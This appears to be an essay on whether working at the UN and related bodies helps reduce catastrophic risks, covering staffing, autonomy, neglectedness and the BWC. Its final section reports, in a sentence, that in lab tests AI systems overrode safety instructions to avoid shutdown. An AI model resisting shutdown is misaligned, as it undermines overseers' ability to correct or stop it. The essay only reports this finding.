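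The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) shows how a bad location might make it harder for an institution to attract and keep talented staff. Its secretariat is in Georgetown, the capital of Guyana. Guyana was fairly prosperous by world standards in 1960 but later became one of the poorest countries in the Americas, with a lot of violent crime. Consultants reported in 2012 that the secretariat used to attract the "cream of the crop", but that young professionals now stayed just long enough to improve their CVs, and many of the committed people at the top were past retirement age.

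Each additional point on Gray's scale of relative hardship was associated with about five times the odds of being a zombie, after adjusting for members' wealth, their conflicts, the secretariat's autonomy and several other factors. Georgetown averaged about one point, and an otherwise typical organisation with that score was about as likely to be a zombie as to be alive. Organisations whose secretariats had more say over policy were also more likely to be alive. But the figures for hardship pay begin in 1997, so the test of staffing covers only the later part of the period.

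Good staff could be a result of an organisation's success, because people like to work for successful organisations. This would be a serious problem if Gray had measured the quality of recruits directly. The indirect measure avoids most of it, because a trade body's success is unlikely to change the murder rate in its host city. States might also put organisations they don't care about in unpopular cities. Gray thinks this is unlikely, because states don't have to create an organisation at all, and Guyana's decline came after CARICOM was already based there.

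A bigger worry is that hardship pay measures much more than staffing. The crime and instability that put off a good economist can also put off investors, shippers and visiting ministers. Gray got similar results using a city's flight connections instead of hardship pay, but good flights probably help ministers attend meetings at least as much as they help a secretariat recruit. So the study gives some reason to think that an organisation that can't attract good people will decay, but it doesn't show that better recruits would revive most of the zombies.

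The finding applies poorly to catastrophic risk. Trade bodies have an obvious output, but a security body may be doing its job when nothing happens. Gray notes that some security organisations lie dormant until members need them, as a Caribbean defence group has mostly done since the invasion of Grenada in 1983. The main bodies that deal with nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI are also based in Geneva, Vienna and New York, so an undesirable location doesn't explain whatever problems they have.

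### Expertise and the freedom to use it

Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) measured performance more directly, by combining the ratings that the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments had given 53 international organisations on criteria such as results, costs and openness. Lall also asked the heads of those organisations who proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda in practice. Their answers, together with information on voting and funding, were used to give each organisation an autonomy score from zero to six.

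Organisations with more autonomy in practice performed better. Each extra point of autonomy was associated with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from zero to one. Autonomy on paper had no clear connection with performance, because governments often ignore the rules they wrote. The number of staff had no consistent connection with performance either.

Lall illustrates the argument with two food agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), chosen because they look similar.

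| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | About 4,000 | About 4,000 |
| Average rating among 50 bodies | Fifth lowest | Eighth highest |
| Who proposes policy in practice | Committees of government delegates | Mostly the staff |
| How governments decide | Nearly always by consensus, despite rules for voting | Usually by consensus, but with votes on sensitive matters |

The FAO's constitution gives its Director-General the job of proposing action, but a senior official told Lall that member states "dominate every aspect of the policy-making process". In the 1940s, food-exporting countries blocked a plan for a world food reserve because they feared lower prices. The WFP's officials, by contrast, got projects approved in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies during the Cold War, despite informal opposition from the United States, their largest donor.

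Staff expertise is part of Lall's explanation, because governments find it harder to interfere in work they don't understand. Lall recorded the share of each organisation's senior managers who had an advanced qualification in its field. At the FAO in 2011, only the Director-General had one in agricultural science or public health. Having all senior managers qualified, rather than none, was associated with about 0.9 points more autonomy. If the whole effect works through autonomy, and each point of autonomy adds 0.11 to performance, that would improve performance by about 0.1 points.

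That is far from certain. To show that autonomy causes good performance and not the other way round, Lall had to assume that expertise improves performance only by helping institutions stay independent of governments. But experts may also do better work, as supporters of technical careers believe. In that case, Lall's method attributes some of the effect of expertise to autonomy.

The ratings are also open to dispute. In the comments on *EA and the United Nations*, a critic pointed out that another index of aid quality ranked the WFP last of 40 donors in 2018. A reader replied that the index seemed to mark agencies down for handing out food themselves instead of giving money to governments. The British and Australian evaluators had used data from the same index as a cross-check. If experts can't agree on whether the WFP is excellent or terrible, small differences in ratings deserve little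 weight. More than three-quarters of the organisations Lall studied also work on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, so the results may not hold for arms control.

Still, Lall's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these institutions mainly need more or cleverer staff. Two secretariats of the same size, in the same city and working on the same subject, can perform very differently because governments leave one of them alone. Lall has since gone further, telling the University of Oxford that institutions can be effective only if powerful members don't capture them for narrow foreign policy ends.

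Gray's more recent work also moves away from a general complaint about staff. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), a brief for the United Nations University, replaces the "zombie" category with "stagnation" and adds a category for organisations that are changing into something else. Its framework compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. A stagnant organisation has not necessarily failed, because if it keeps meeting, it keeps its legal authority and experience for when governments want to use them.

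The brief's most useful advice is to find out why an organisation is stuck before trying to reform it. If its members don't want it to do more, it needs political support, and better staff will make little difference. It needs more capacity if members want results that the secretariat can't deliver. The Biological Weapons Convention mostly has the political problem. A better secretariat could have improved the 2001 draft on inspections, but it could hardly have made the United States accept any version.

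### How the UN hires

There is little direct evidence that UN staff lack general ability. An older inspection concluded that the UN's competitive entrance examination at the time supplied "highly qualified professional staff at entry level". This is only the inspectors' judgement, and the UN has since replaced the examination, but it suggests that able people applied and that the UN could identify them.

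Even a very high number of applicants would not show whether these institutions lack talent. HR Dive (2026) describes a survey by Employ, a recruiting software firm, in which companies in ordinary industries such as retail and manufacturing received an average of 258 applications per job in 2025, up from 207 the year before. When applying takes a few minutes, 258 applications may include fifty good candidates or none.

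The UN system's outside inspectors, the Joint Inspection Unit, are much more critical of the hiring process. Their *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices in the United Nations system* (Hoshino, 2026) examined 28 organisations. People widely see recruitment there as cumbersome, and the review found long delays, too little transparency and computer systems that don't work together. These problems make hiring needlessly hard, but the UN could still end up with good people.

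The UN probably does lose some candidates because it hires slowly. Its *staffing timelines* guidance, last changed in 2023, sets managers a target of filling fixed-term posts in 120 days on average, from the start of the selection to its completion. The companies in Employ's survey took 64 days to fill a job. The two measures may not match exactly, but a machine-learning engineer with three other offers is unlikely to wait four months, whereas someone who has always wanted to work for the UN might. Slow hiring may therefore reduce the technical knowledge of the UN's staff more than their commitment.

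The Secretariat has been trying to fix this since 2022 through Staff Selection 2.0, which UN Today describes as an overhaul of a 14-year-old system. The UN's internal auditors found in OIOS's *Audit of implementation of the People Strategy in the Secretariat* (2025) that eight of the programme's nine projects were under way in January 2025 and the ninth had not started. The UN had chosen project managers, but money problems delayed their start.

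The auditors also asked staff from ten UN offices what stopped them from planning their workforce properly. One review had concluded that an office needed about 100 more posts, but managers requested and got 11. The offices also had small training budgets. On average, only 1.2% of staff resigned in a year, which made it hard to bring in people with new skills.

Few resignations could mean that staff are committed, or that they could not earn as much elsewhere. The workforce is also getting older. The UN Advisory Committee that examines the organisation's budget put the average age at 47.3 years in 2023, even though the UN had been recruiting more young people. The committee attributed this to high retention and a rise in the retirement age from 62 to 65. A secretariat can have thousands of capable staff and still lack the skills for a new problem, because it hired most of them to work on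 the problems of twenty years ago.

### Technical knowledge and commitment

80,000 Hours says, without giving figures, that most diplomats lack technical training. This is plausible, since foreign services mostly recruit generalists, but the claim is about national diplomats, not the staff of international institutions. Secretariats differ a lot in their technical expertise. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, including the engineers and physicists it needs to inspect uranium plants. The unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has about four. Governments set up both, and they gave the convention no inspections to carry out, so its lack of biologists reflects what its members wanted more than who applied.

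The Secretariat's plans show which skills it thinks it lacks. According to OIOS, officials chose five to develop first: data analysis, digital transformation, innovation, strategic foresight and behavioural science. They also wrote 45 new job descriptions for data specialists, which might bring in some people who could learn to evaluate AI systems. But most of the five skills are about running a modern office, and none would help anyone judge the danger of an altered virus.

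An institution can also consult outside experts, as the UN does through its scientific panel on AI. This is much quicker than hiring the same number of specialists through the normal process. But someone on the permanent staff still has to know what to ask the panel and what its answers mean for a draft resolution. A few people who understand both the subject and the institution may therefore be more useful than a large technical department.

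Nobody seems to have counted how many officials care especially about catastrophic risk. The number is probably small, because few people in any profession think much about human extinction and officials' work programmes mostly concern smaller disasters. It is harder to say whether having more such officials would change anything.

Recruiters have worried about the motives of international staff from the beginning. The founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, wanted "international men" who would put cooperation above their own country's interests, but they hired many people through personal connections. In September 1939, when the League and the International Labour Organization let their officials leave with full benefits, only about a quarter chose to stay (Kim and Gray 2025, *The Determinants of 'International Men'*).

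People who had worked for their own governments were much more likely to leave. At the International Labour Organization, though not at the League, people with longer service were more likely to stay. So background seems to affect commitment, and some organisations may be able to instil it. But staying in a job in Geneva as war breaks out shows loyalty to an institution, which is different from wanting that institution to work on the worst risks. A longtermist recruit might want that without feeling loyal to the institution, and leave as soon as another job looked more useful.

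### Nationality and senior posts

The UN Charter requires the organisation to hire for efficiency, competence and integrity, and also to recruit from as many countries as possible. For a limited set of professional posts, the Secretariat sets a "desirable range" for how many nationals of each member state it should employ. The range depends mainly on how much the state pays the UN and on membership itself, with a small allowance for population. Countries below their range get some preference in recruitment.

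These rules exclude some good people. The UK government's *Working for international organisations* explained that Britain was not eligible for the UN's entry programme for young professionals in 2015, so British candidates could not apply unless they had another nationality. But the rules don't necessarily make the staff worse. Every large country has more able people than the UN could ever employ, and a secretariat made up of Britons and Americans would find it harder to win everyone else's trust.

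The rules have not solved the problem of representation either. At a budget meeting in February 2026, developing countries complained that many posts in this category were empty and that few people apply from countries with no nationals on the staff (UN Transcripts, *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting*, 2026). They wanted more active recruitment and enough cash to fill the posts.

Political bargaining matters more at the top. By custom, a few powerful states hold particular senior jobs. A British official has run the UN's humanitarian office since 2007, and a French one has run peacekeeping since 1997. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so this custom excludes more than 99% of them from the top humanitarian job, whatever their qualifications. Governments also prepare candidates. In 2015 the UK government supported recruitment on merit but also kept a register of senior managers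 it could put forward for important international posts.

António Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and the choice of his successor shows how much depends on politics even when the candidates are strong. Early contenders included Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the IAEA, and Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, a former vice-president who ran the UN's trade and development body. Any candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and no veto, before the General Assembly makes the appointment.

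Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, even one whom the other fourteen members support. In 1996, the United States alone blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Anyone who wants the job therefore has reason to avoid offending Washington, Beijing or Moscow for years beforehand. This may weed out the boldest people, though not reliably. U Thant was a compromise between the superpowers, but he still refused an American request to delay his appeal to both sides during the Cuban missile crisis.

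### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Most arguments about a talent shortage date from before the UN began to shrink. Guterres launched the UN80 reform in March 2025, as member states paid late or cut their contributions. The reform aims to reduce costs, merge offices and review the thousands of mandates that governments have given the UN.

In February 2026 a staff union representative told the UN's budget committee that nearly 3,000 posts had been cut in the past year, according to UN Transcripts. According to the same record, the Secretariat had also approved 1,093 requests to leave early by mid-January. The Secretariat had 35,840 staff at the end of 2023, so 3,000 posts would be about 8% of that total. *Fewer Roles, More Applicants* (2026), an article by the recruitment site Impactpool, cites UN News for a much larger cut of 21% in 2026. The two figures are compatible if the 21% covers only posts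 funded by the regular budget, which are well under half of all posts.

The wider UN system is shrinking too. *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, by FICSA, a federation of staff associations, reports that a committee of UN managers heard that the system's total revenue would fall by about 21% between 2024 and 2027. The largest reductions are in humanitarian aid and peace operations. UN peacekeeping has some of the best evidence of any multilateral work, so donors are also cutting work that appears to be effective.

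The WHO has fared even worse since the United States, its largest donor, announced that it would leave. It cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, and in November 2025 it expected to lose about 2,400 of its 9,400 posts by mid-2026. For several years after Covid-19, people who wanted to prevent pandemics could reasonably hope that the WHO would hire more of them, but many are now competing for jobs with former WHO staff who have twenty years' experience.

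Cuts of this kind are a poor way to improve a workforce. A hiring freeze leaves posts empty as they fall vacant, whether or not the work is important. When an organisation asks for volunteers to leave, it is likely to lose people close to retirement, but also people who can easily find a better job. The unions' representative said the cuts were making it harder to bring in younger staff, and that the UN was relying more on contractors, who do similar work with less protection. The Secretariat may end up with fewer able people even though more able people are looking for work there.

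### People, money or freedom?

In most of the UN, money now seems to be a tighter constraint than the supply of capable people. A unit of ten that had lost two posts would gain two people's work by getting them back, even if it filled both with ordinary staff, but only 0.3 of a person's work by filling its next vacancy with someone 30% better than the runner-up. Another excellent applicant doesn't help a unit that can't hire, and in a unit that can, they take the place of someone nearly as good.

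When an outside donor pays a newcomer's salary, the institution gains a person without using its regular budget. Some governments pay for junior professionals to work at the UN for a couple of years. In 2015 Britain planned to fund up to 22 such placements over three years. Foundations sometimes pay for research posts as well. However, the post may disappear when the grant ends, and the donor gets some influence over what the institution works on.

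Money would not be enough where governments refuse to let officials act, and hiring more staff who care about catastrophic risk runs into the same problem in some jobs. Someone who designs exercises for health emergencies may be free to choose an engineered pathogen instead of another influenza, so caring about the worst cases could change what dozens of governments practise. But someone servicing a negotiation, whatever their own priorities, has to produce the documents that delegates ask for. The critic of *EA and the United Nations* was probably too pessimistic in suggesting that even a thousand bright recruits might have little effect, but might well be right if those recruits all took jobs like servicing negotiations.

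If the problem is a lack of freedom, some of the best opportunities may be outside the secretariat. National diplomats and officials in capitals decide how much room international staff get. Lall found that international bodies had more autonomy when they worked closely with well-resourced outside organisations that shared their goals, since these partners could lobby governments, publicise interference and provide money. Most of the FAO's partnerships did not meet that standard, and 58% were purely symbolic. An adviser who signs a memorandum with a UN agency has achieved little unless the two then work together.

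One more person with the right knowledge could still matter a great deal in some places, probably small units with secure funding, a technical subject and a mandate that governments want carried out. A biologist or AI researcher thinking of joining one could first check whether its posts have money beyond next year, whether its last few proposals came from staff or from delegations, and whether anyone there already knows the subject.

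## Is this work neglected?

Lisa G urged effective altruists to work in and around the UN, arguing that their movement neglected it. Critics answered that the UN already has an enormous budget and tens of thousands of staff. Both claims can be true, because effective altruists may give little attention to an institution that gets plenty of resources from others.

Lisa G was probably right about the movement. The EA Forum's *United Nations* page lists only 21 posts between March 2019 and April 2026. Authors don't label every relevant post, so the true number is higher, but 21 is very few for a forum this busy. Readers do take an interest when there is something concrete to discuss. A summary of *Our Common Agenda* got 322 points from reader votes, compared with 40 for Lisa G's general appeal.

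A movement's absence from an institution matters only if its members would do something there that the existing staff don't, such as preparing for engineered pandemics as well as influenza.

### The argument from size

Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb, wrote the main critical comment under Lisa G's post. Leech posted under the username "technicalities", and another version of that profile shows the name Gavin and links to Leech's website.

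Leech objected that Lisa G had not mentioned what the UN costs, or the money and careers that trying to fix it would take. Leech estimated that the UN spent about $62.6 billion in 2020, roughly 40 times as much as effective altruists did, and argued that it clearly did not do 40 times as much good. Leech added that the estimate probably counted some money twice.

The ratio of 40 looks too low. It implies that effective altruists were spending about $1.6 billion a year, but the true figure was probably nearer $0.5 billion. That would put the ratio above 100 and strengthen Leech's case. However, the $62.6 billion covers the entire UN system, and most of it goes to things like food, refugees, vaccines and peacekeeping. Another commenter pointed out that the UN's regular budget, which pays for its central work, was $5.8 billion for 2018 and 2019 together. That is about $2.9 billion a year, less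 than a twentieth of Leech's figure.

Average cost-effectiveness is also the wrong measure for someone choosing a job, because governments will pay for the UN whether or not that person joins it. Suppose a programme spends $100 million a year but does only as much good as $10 million spent well. An official who makes it 5% more effective adds as much good each year as $500,000 spent well, which is more than most people could donate. Leech anticipated this argument and replied that reform seems "prohibitively hard".

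Leech's reasons were that nobody can steer an organisation so large and divided, that it is a product of national incentives, and that it already contains 44,000 "former idealists". The Secretariat used to have roughly that many staff. The organisations that spend the $62.6 billion employ well over 100,000 people, so the thousand bright recruits Leech imagined would be less than 1% of their staff.

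Leech also mentioned two idealistic friends of friends who joined the UN straight after university and left within a couple of years, shocked by the hospitality budgets and the rigid bureaucracy. Their story is a fair warning about morale. Leech also cited the $237 million that the UN spent in 2011 on coordinating its own parts, but that was under 1% of the whole system's spending.

Most of this is about tractability rather than neglectedness. If national incentives keep the UN from changing, it would be about as hard to change if it had 4,000 staff instead of 44,000.

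### Is the World Food Programme the worst of 40 donors?

Leech estimated the UN's cost-effectiveness by looking at the parts Leech thought most likely to do well, its development programme and the WFP. Leech left out COVAX, Lisa G's main example, because other organisations ran it with help from the WHO and UNICEF. The case against the WFP rested on two numbers.

Leech reported that it ranked last among 40 donors in QuODA, the aid-quality index mentioned earlier. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, sets out the methodology in *Quality of Official Development Assistance* (2018). The Center scores 27 countries and 13 multilateral agencies on 24 indicators, then converts each score into standard deviations above or below the average donor. A donor's overall score is the simple average of these results.

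The reader who objected to the ranking was referring to one indicator, on which the WFP came third from the bottom. The indicator measures how much of a donor's aid recipient governments can plan with, and it excludes food and humanitarian aid, which make up most of what the WFP provides.

That indicator alone can't explain why the WFP came last. Two of the 24 indicators don't apply to multilateral agencies, so each of the other 22 makes up about 4.5% of the WFP's score. A result two standard deviations below average on one of them lowers the overall score by only 0.09 of a standard deviation. But several others have a similar fault. Donors lose points if their aid bypasses the recipient government's budget and administration, or is spread over many countries. An agency that feeds people in civil wars can hardly avoid doing both.

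The Center for Global Development had warned against this use of the index. It designed QuODA to check whether donors keep their promises about how they give aid, not to measure what the aid achieves, and it noted that adding up the indicators treats them all as equally important. It still published a ranking in *How Do You Measure Aid Quality and Who Ranks Highest?* (2018). Every UN agency is in the bottom half, and Germany is last among the countries, though the Center denied that this made German aid the worst.

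Leech's second number came from a 2008 study by William Easterly and Tobias Pfutze, in which the World Food Programme (WFP) gave out $30,000 of aid per employee, compared with an average of $1 million. The WFP disputed this in *Response to Working Paper by Dr. William Easterly and Tobias Pfutze* (2008), calculating $290,000 per employee from a budget of $2.9 billion and about 10,000 staff. Easterly and Pfutze replied in *Response to World Food Programme's Comments on Working Paper* (2008) that they had used an OECD database, which recorded only $268 million of aid from the WFP in 2004. The number Leech quoted was therefore probably about ten times too low, but as Easterly and Pfutze pointed out, using $290,000 instead would only move the WFP from 35th to 33rd out of 35 agencies.

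Aid per employee is a poor measure of efficiency. Suppose an agency distributes $10 million of food a year with 100 employees, or $100,000 each. If it lays off 90 of them and hires a contractor to do their work, the figure rises to $1 million, even though the agency delivers no more food. Leech replied to a similar point that UNICEF's work is also labour-intensive. That would be a reason to compare the WFP with UNICEF, but not with the average donor.

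The WFP may still be inefficient, and Leech had heard horror stories from development economists. But these two numbers are weak evidence of inefficiency, and they are irrelevant to whether a biologist should join an arms control office.

### Parts of the UN

One reader replied that Leech had missed the point, because the UN matters as a forum where governments make policy. The reader added that the UN has hundreds of separate parts, so someone can improve one of them without trying to reform the whole organization.

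This seems to me the strongest reply in the thread.

The right comparison is therefore between one office and another job, not between the UN and the effective altruism movement. Leech still wanted estimates of what such work achieves, which was a fair request, and added that all four insiders Leech had spoken to were extremely negative about the UN.

Leech did give way on peacekeeping after a friend pointed out that peacekeepers seemed very cost-effective and hard to replace, and agreed that a proper analysis should probably start there. Gilbert (2024), in *The Structural Transformation Case For Peacekeeping*, is sympathetic to peacekeeping but less impressed by its cost-effectiveness. In a quick 2022 estimate, Gilbert put it at about half as good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and far below the best charities.

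Governments seem to neglect peacekeeping. Gilbert notes that the number of peacekeepers has hardly changed since 2010, although more people are dying in conflicts. For 2026, the United Nations proposed cutting 13.5% of the posts in an account that pays for headquarters support to peacekeeping. But peacekeeping lacks money, troops and the Security Council's approval, none of which another civilian applicant can provide.

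### Counting by office

Neglect is better judged by the number of people working on a problem than by the size of the organisation, since staff who deliver food in Sudan don't make another expert on pathogens any less useful. Very few people at the UN work on catastrophic risks.

| Office | Relevant work | Staff | Core budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC Implementation Support Unit | Services the treaty's meetings and helps members carry it out | About 4 | $2.1 million, including meetings |
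| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | Supports talks on nuclear, biological and other weapons | About 60 | About $15 million |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Supports the UN's work on AI | Probably a few dozen | Probably a few million dollars |
| UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | Serves the asteroid mission planning group, among many other tasks | About 25 | About $5 million |

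The figure for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) comes from *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory brochure with information from September 2024. The other figures are rough and cover the offices before the recent cuts took full effect. They leave out posts that governments and foundations pay for voluntarily, which are a large share of all posts in disarmament.

A problem can get plenty of attention even if the international office assigned to it is small. The International Asteroid Warning Network has hardly any staff of its own because observatories and space agencies do the work. NASA alone spends well over $100 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them. Another person at the UN's space office would make little difference to this work.

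### Does the BWC cost less than a McDonald's?

People who think biological risks are neglected often say that the BWC has a smaller budget than a McDonald's restaurant. Toby Ord made the comparison famous in *The Precipice* (2020), when the budget was $1.4 million.

The average McDonald's restaurant still costs slightly more to run than the Biological Weapons Convention, though the gap has narrowed. McDonald's roughly 43,000 restaurants sell about $130 billion of food a year, or $3 million each (nearer $4 million in the United States). If running costs take up 80% of sales, the average restaurant costs $2.4 million a year to run. Divided equally among the 187 countries that belonged to the treaty in 2024, the convention's budget would come to about $11,000 each.

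However, the core budget leaves out substantial funding. UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the EU has given more than €14 million since 2006, or perhaps US$800,000 a year, mostly to help developing countries. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* (2026) describes a three-year project worth C$4.5 million, or about US$1.1 million a year. Adding these to the core budget brings the total to about US$4 million a year, roughly the annual sales of one McDonald's in the United States.

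The comparison shows how little governments pay for the treaty's central office, but it doesn't measure what the world spends on preventing biological attacks. The United States alone spends billions of dollars a year on biodefence, and governments also pay the national diplomats who work on the treaty. One extra person adds 25% to a support unit of four, but only 0.1% to the total effort if 1,000 people around the world work on the treaty in some way.

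### Would someone else do the job?

An office can be short of staff and still have plenty of good applicants for every vacancy. An applicant's counterfactual impact therefore depends on how much of the same work someone else would do if the applicant turned the job down.

Suppose Ana is offered a general political post, and Ben is the runner-up. Either of them would do 100 units of good a year there. Ana is also offered a specialist post, which will stay empty if she declines. She would do 60 units a year in it. Whoever ends up with neither post will take an ordinary job and do 40 units a year.

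| | Ana accepts | Ana declines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General post | Ana 100 + Ben 40 = 140 | Ben 100 + Ana 40 = 140 | 0 |
| Specialist post | Ana 60 | Ana 40 | 20 |

In the second row, nobody is displaced, so Ben's work is the same either way and doesn't affect the comparison. Ana does more good by taking the specialist post than the ordinary job, even though the specialist post looks less important.

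The result can easily change. Suppose Ben also cares about catastrophic risk, and would take a research job worth 80 units if Ana beat him to the general post. If she accepts it, the total is then 180 units instead of 140, a gain of 40, which is twice what she would add in the specialist post. Most of the benefit comes from Ben's next job. This assumes the research job would otherwise be empty. If Ben displaces a third person, we have to ask what that person does, and so on until somebody fills a post that would have stayed vacant or leaves the field.

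Empty posts also tend to get filled. Suppose that if Ana doesn't take the specialist post, it goes to someone else after four months, and that this person would do 50 units a year in it and 40 elsewhere. Together, the two of them would produce 100 units in the first year if Ana takes the post and about 87 if she doesn't, so her taking it adds about 13. From the second year on, it adds only 10 a year.

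Someone deciding whether to apply could ask the hiring manager how long the last vacancy took to fill, how many people could have done the job, and where the runner-up went.

Governments probably neglect the BWC support unit, but it probably has no shortage of applicants. Vacancies are rare because it has so few posts, and many people with degrees in arms control would like to work there.

### Small because it is weak

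Governments sometimes keep an office small because they don't want it to do much. The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit has no inspections to run, so it mainly organises meetings, helps countries carry out the treaty and provides information. In 2025, for instance, it wrote a background paper for a UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. When several African countries wanted help carrying out the treaty at home, the unit had to look for outside funding, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

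Governments can create a stronger body when they want one, as they did for the treaty on chemical weapons. That treaty has its own organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, with about 500 staff, inspectors and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. The OPCW's Director-General drafts the budget, and an executive council of member states considers it before the full membership votes (OPCW, 2025). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no director-general or executive council.

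The BWC needs only small sums, but its members have not always paid them. In 2017, its three-person support unit was at risk of closing because of unpaid contributions, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017). The ambassadors of Russia, Britain and the United States wrote to the other members asking them to pay at once, and the situation then improved somewhat. Depending on governments for funding also gives the unit's staff good reason not to annoy them.

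Neglectedness can therefore mislead when used without the other two factors in the formula. Suppose a four-person unit lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 0.1%, an inspectorate of 500 lowers it by 20%, and each body's effect grows in proportion to its staff. A fifth person would add 25% to the unit's staff and lower the risk by another 0.025%. One more inspector would add only 0.2% to the inspectorate's staff, but would lower the risk by another 0.04%. The extra person does more good at the inspectorate, despite its larger staff, because it can do more about the problem.

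A weak treaty can still be worth having. CBW Events (2026) acknowledges the BWC's reputation for weakness but points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. The support unit helps keep the treaty going. A fifth staff member would make the unit 25% larger and could help more countries pass the laws the treaty requires. That would be useful, but it would be less than 25% of what the world could do about biological weapons.

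The best time to join a small office may be when governments are about to give it more to do. BWC members have been discussing new mechanisms for scientific review and for helping one another carry out the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) leaves further action to the treaty's next review conference, or to a special conference before it. If governments agree to the mechanisms and fund them, the first people hired to run them would have more freedom than usual to decide how the work is done, and a biologist who already knew the treaty would be hard to replace.

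## Is the power held elsewhere?

Staff at the BWC's support unit can help a country write laws against biological weapons, but they can't make it open a laboratory to inspectors. Critics of UN careers would say the UN as a whole has much the same limit. Nine governments own all nuclear weapons, and a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. Someone worried about these dangers might therefore do more by working in Washington, Beijing or Brussels, or at one of those companies.

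Suppose a safety rule would reduce the danger from AI by 10%, and the American government could impose it alone. An official in Washington who makes the rule one percentage point more likely reduces the expected danger by 0.1%. A UN official might make a General Assembly resolution recommending the rule ten points more likely. But if the resolution would make the American government only two points more likely to impose the rule, the UN official makes the rule 0.2 points more likely and reduces the expected danger by 0.02%.

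The result depends heavily on those two points. If the resolution made the American government 20 points more likely to act, the UN official would do twice as much good as the one in Washington. It also matters that far more people compete for influence in Washington than in a small UN office. So the critics need to show both that international bodies hardly influence powerful governments and that an outsider can influence those governments in some other way.

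### Thomson's case for diplomacy

Adam Thomson, a former British diplomat, agrees with the critics about where the power is but still thinks diplomacy is neglected. In 2023 he directed the European Leadership Network, a think tank that tries to prevent war between nuclear powers. In *Getting traction on great power risks*, a speech to an effective altruism conference in London, Thomson (2023) argued that competition between great powers is the largest cause of man-made existential risk, because great powers invent the dangerous technologies, are the most likely to use them, and can block other countries' attempts to control them.

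Thomson saw some good news in this, because there are so few great powers. If the United States, China and Russia made their rivalry less dangerous, smaller risks would become more manageable and other armed states would find it easier to follow their example. The three would not have to stop competing altogether. Thomson said effective altruists had put some effort into modelling great power war, but almost none into working out how to make it less likely.

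Thomson also warned against leaving the work to governments. Only states can make the big security decisions, but their leaders have nationalist publics to satisfy and tend to cut off contact when an adversary behaves badly. Private networks can suggest ideas, bring people together and visit places officials can't. His own network had about 400 members, including former heads of NATO and retired generals from Russian military intelligence.

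Thomson's evidence for what such networks achieve is thin. In January 2022 the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that avoiding war between them was one of their foremost responsibilities. Thomson said his organisation had played the leading role among non-governmental groups in securing the declaration. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. He also credited pressure from the United States, China and India with making President Putin draw back from nuclear threats that October. He may well be right, but that would be a success for three governments, not a network. Thomson had a reason to be optimistic, since he told the audience that his organisation would deserve to close if it couldn't show results.

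A better example is the 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The US government was then refusing to negotiate a test ban, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify one. The scientists showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its soil, which American diplomats could not have arranged under their instructions. But Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, and the monitoring was useful to him because he was looking for a way to prove that he meant it.

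Thomson's claim that only a few states need persuading also applies less widely than it seems. He said in the same speech that every state that owns a weapon has to take part in giving it up, because a single holdout will stop the rest. That means nine states for nuclear weapons, and it could mean nearly every state for engineered pathogens. He expected the number of states to grow as technologies spread, and wanted people to protect the UN, the IAEA and the BWC for that reason. His argument is a good reason to work as a diplomat for a powerful country or at a think tank with contacts in several of them, but a much weaker reason to join a secretariat.

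### What the UN has done about AI

The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the yearly Global Dialogue in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). It appointed the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded vote, so support was less broad than it sounds. But America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic, an American newspaper.

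The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so she seems to have been objecting to what it might lead to. The United States had not given up on the UN altogether, since at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American to the UN's inspection unit without a vote.

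A group of 117 governments could set up a panel against the wishes of the country with the most advanced AI companies, but they had no way to make that country act on the panel's findings.

In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the panel's finding that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In laboratory tests, AI systems had overridden their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

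AI safety researchers already knew all this. The report is more useful to a diplomat from a country with no AI laboratory, who can now cite a scientific assessment that doesn't come from an American company or a Chinese ministry.

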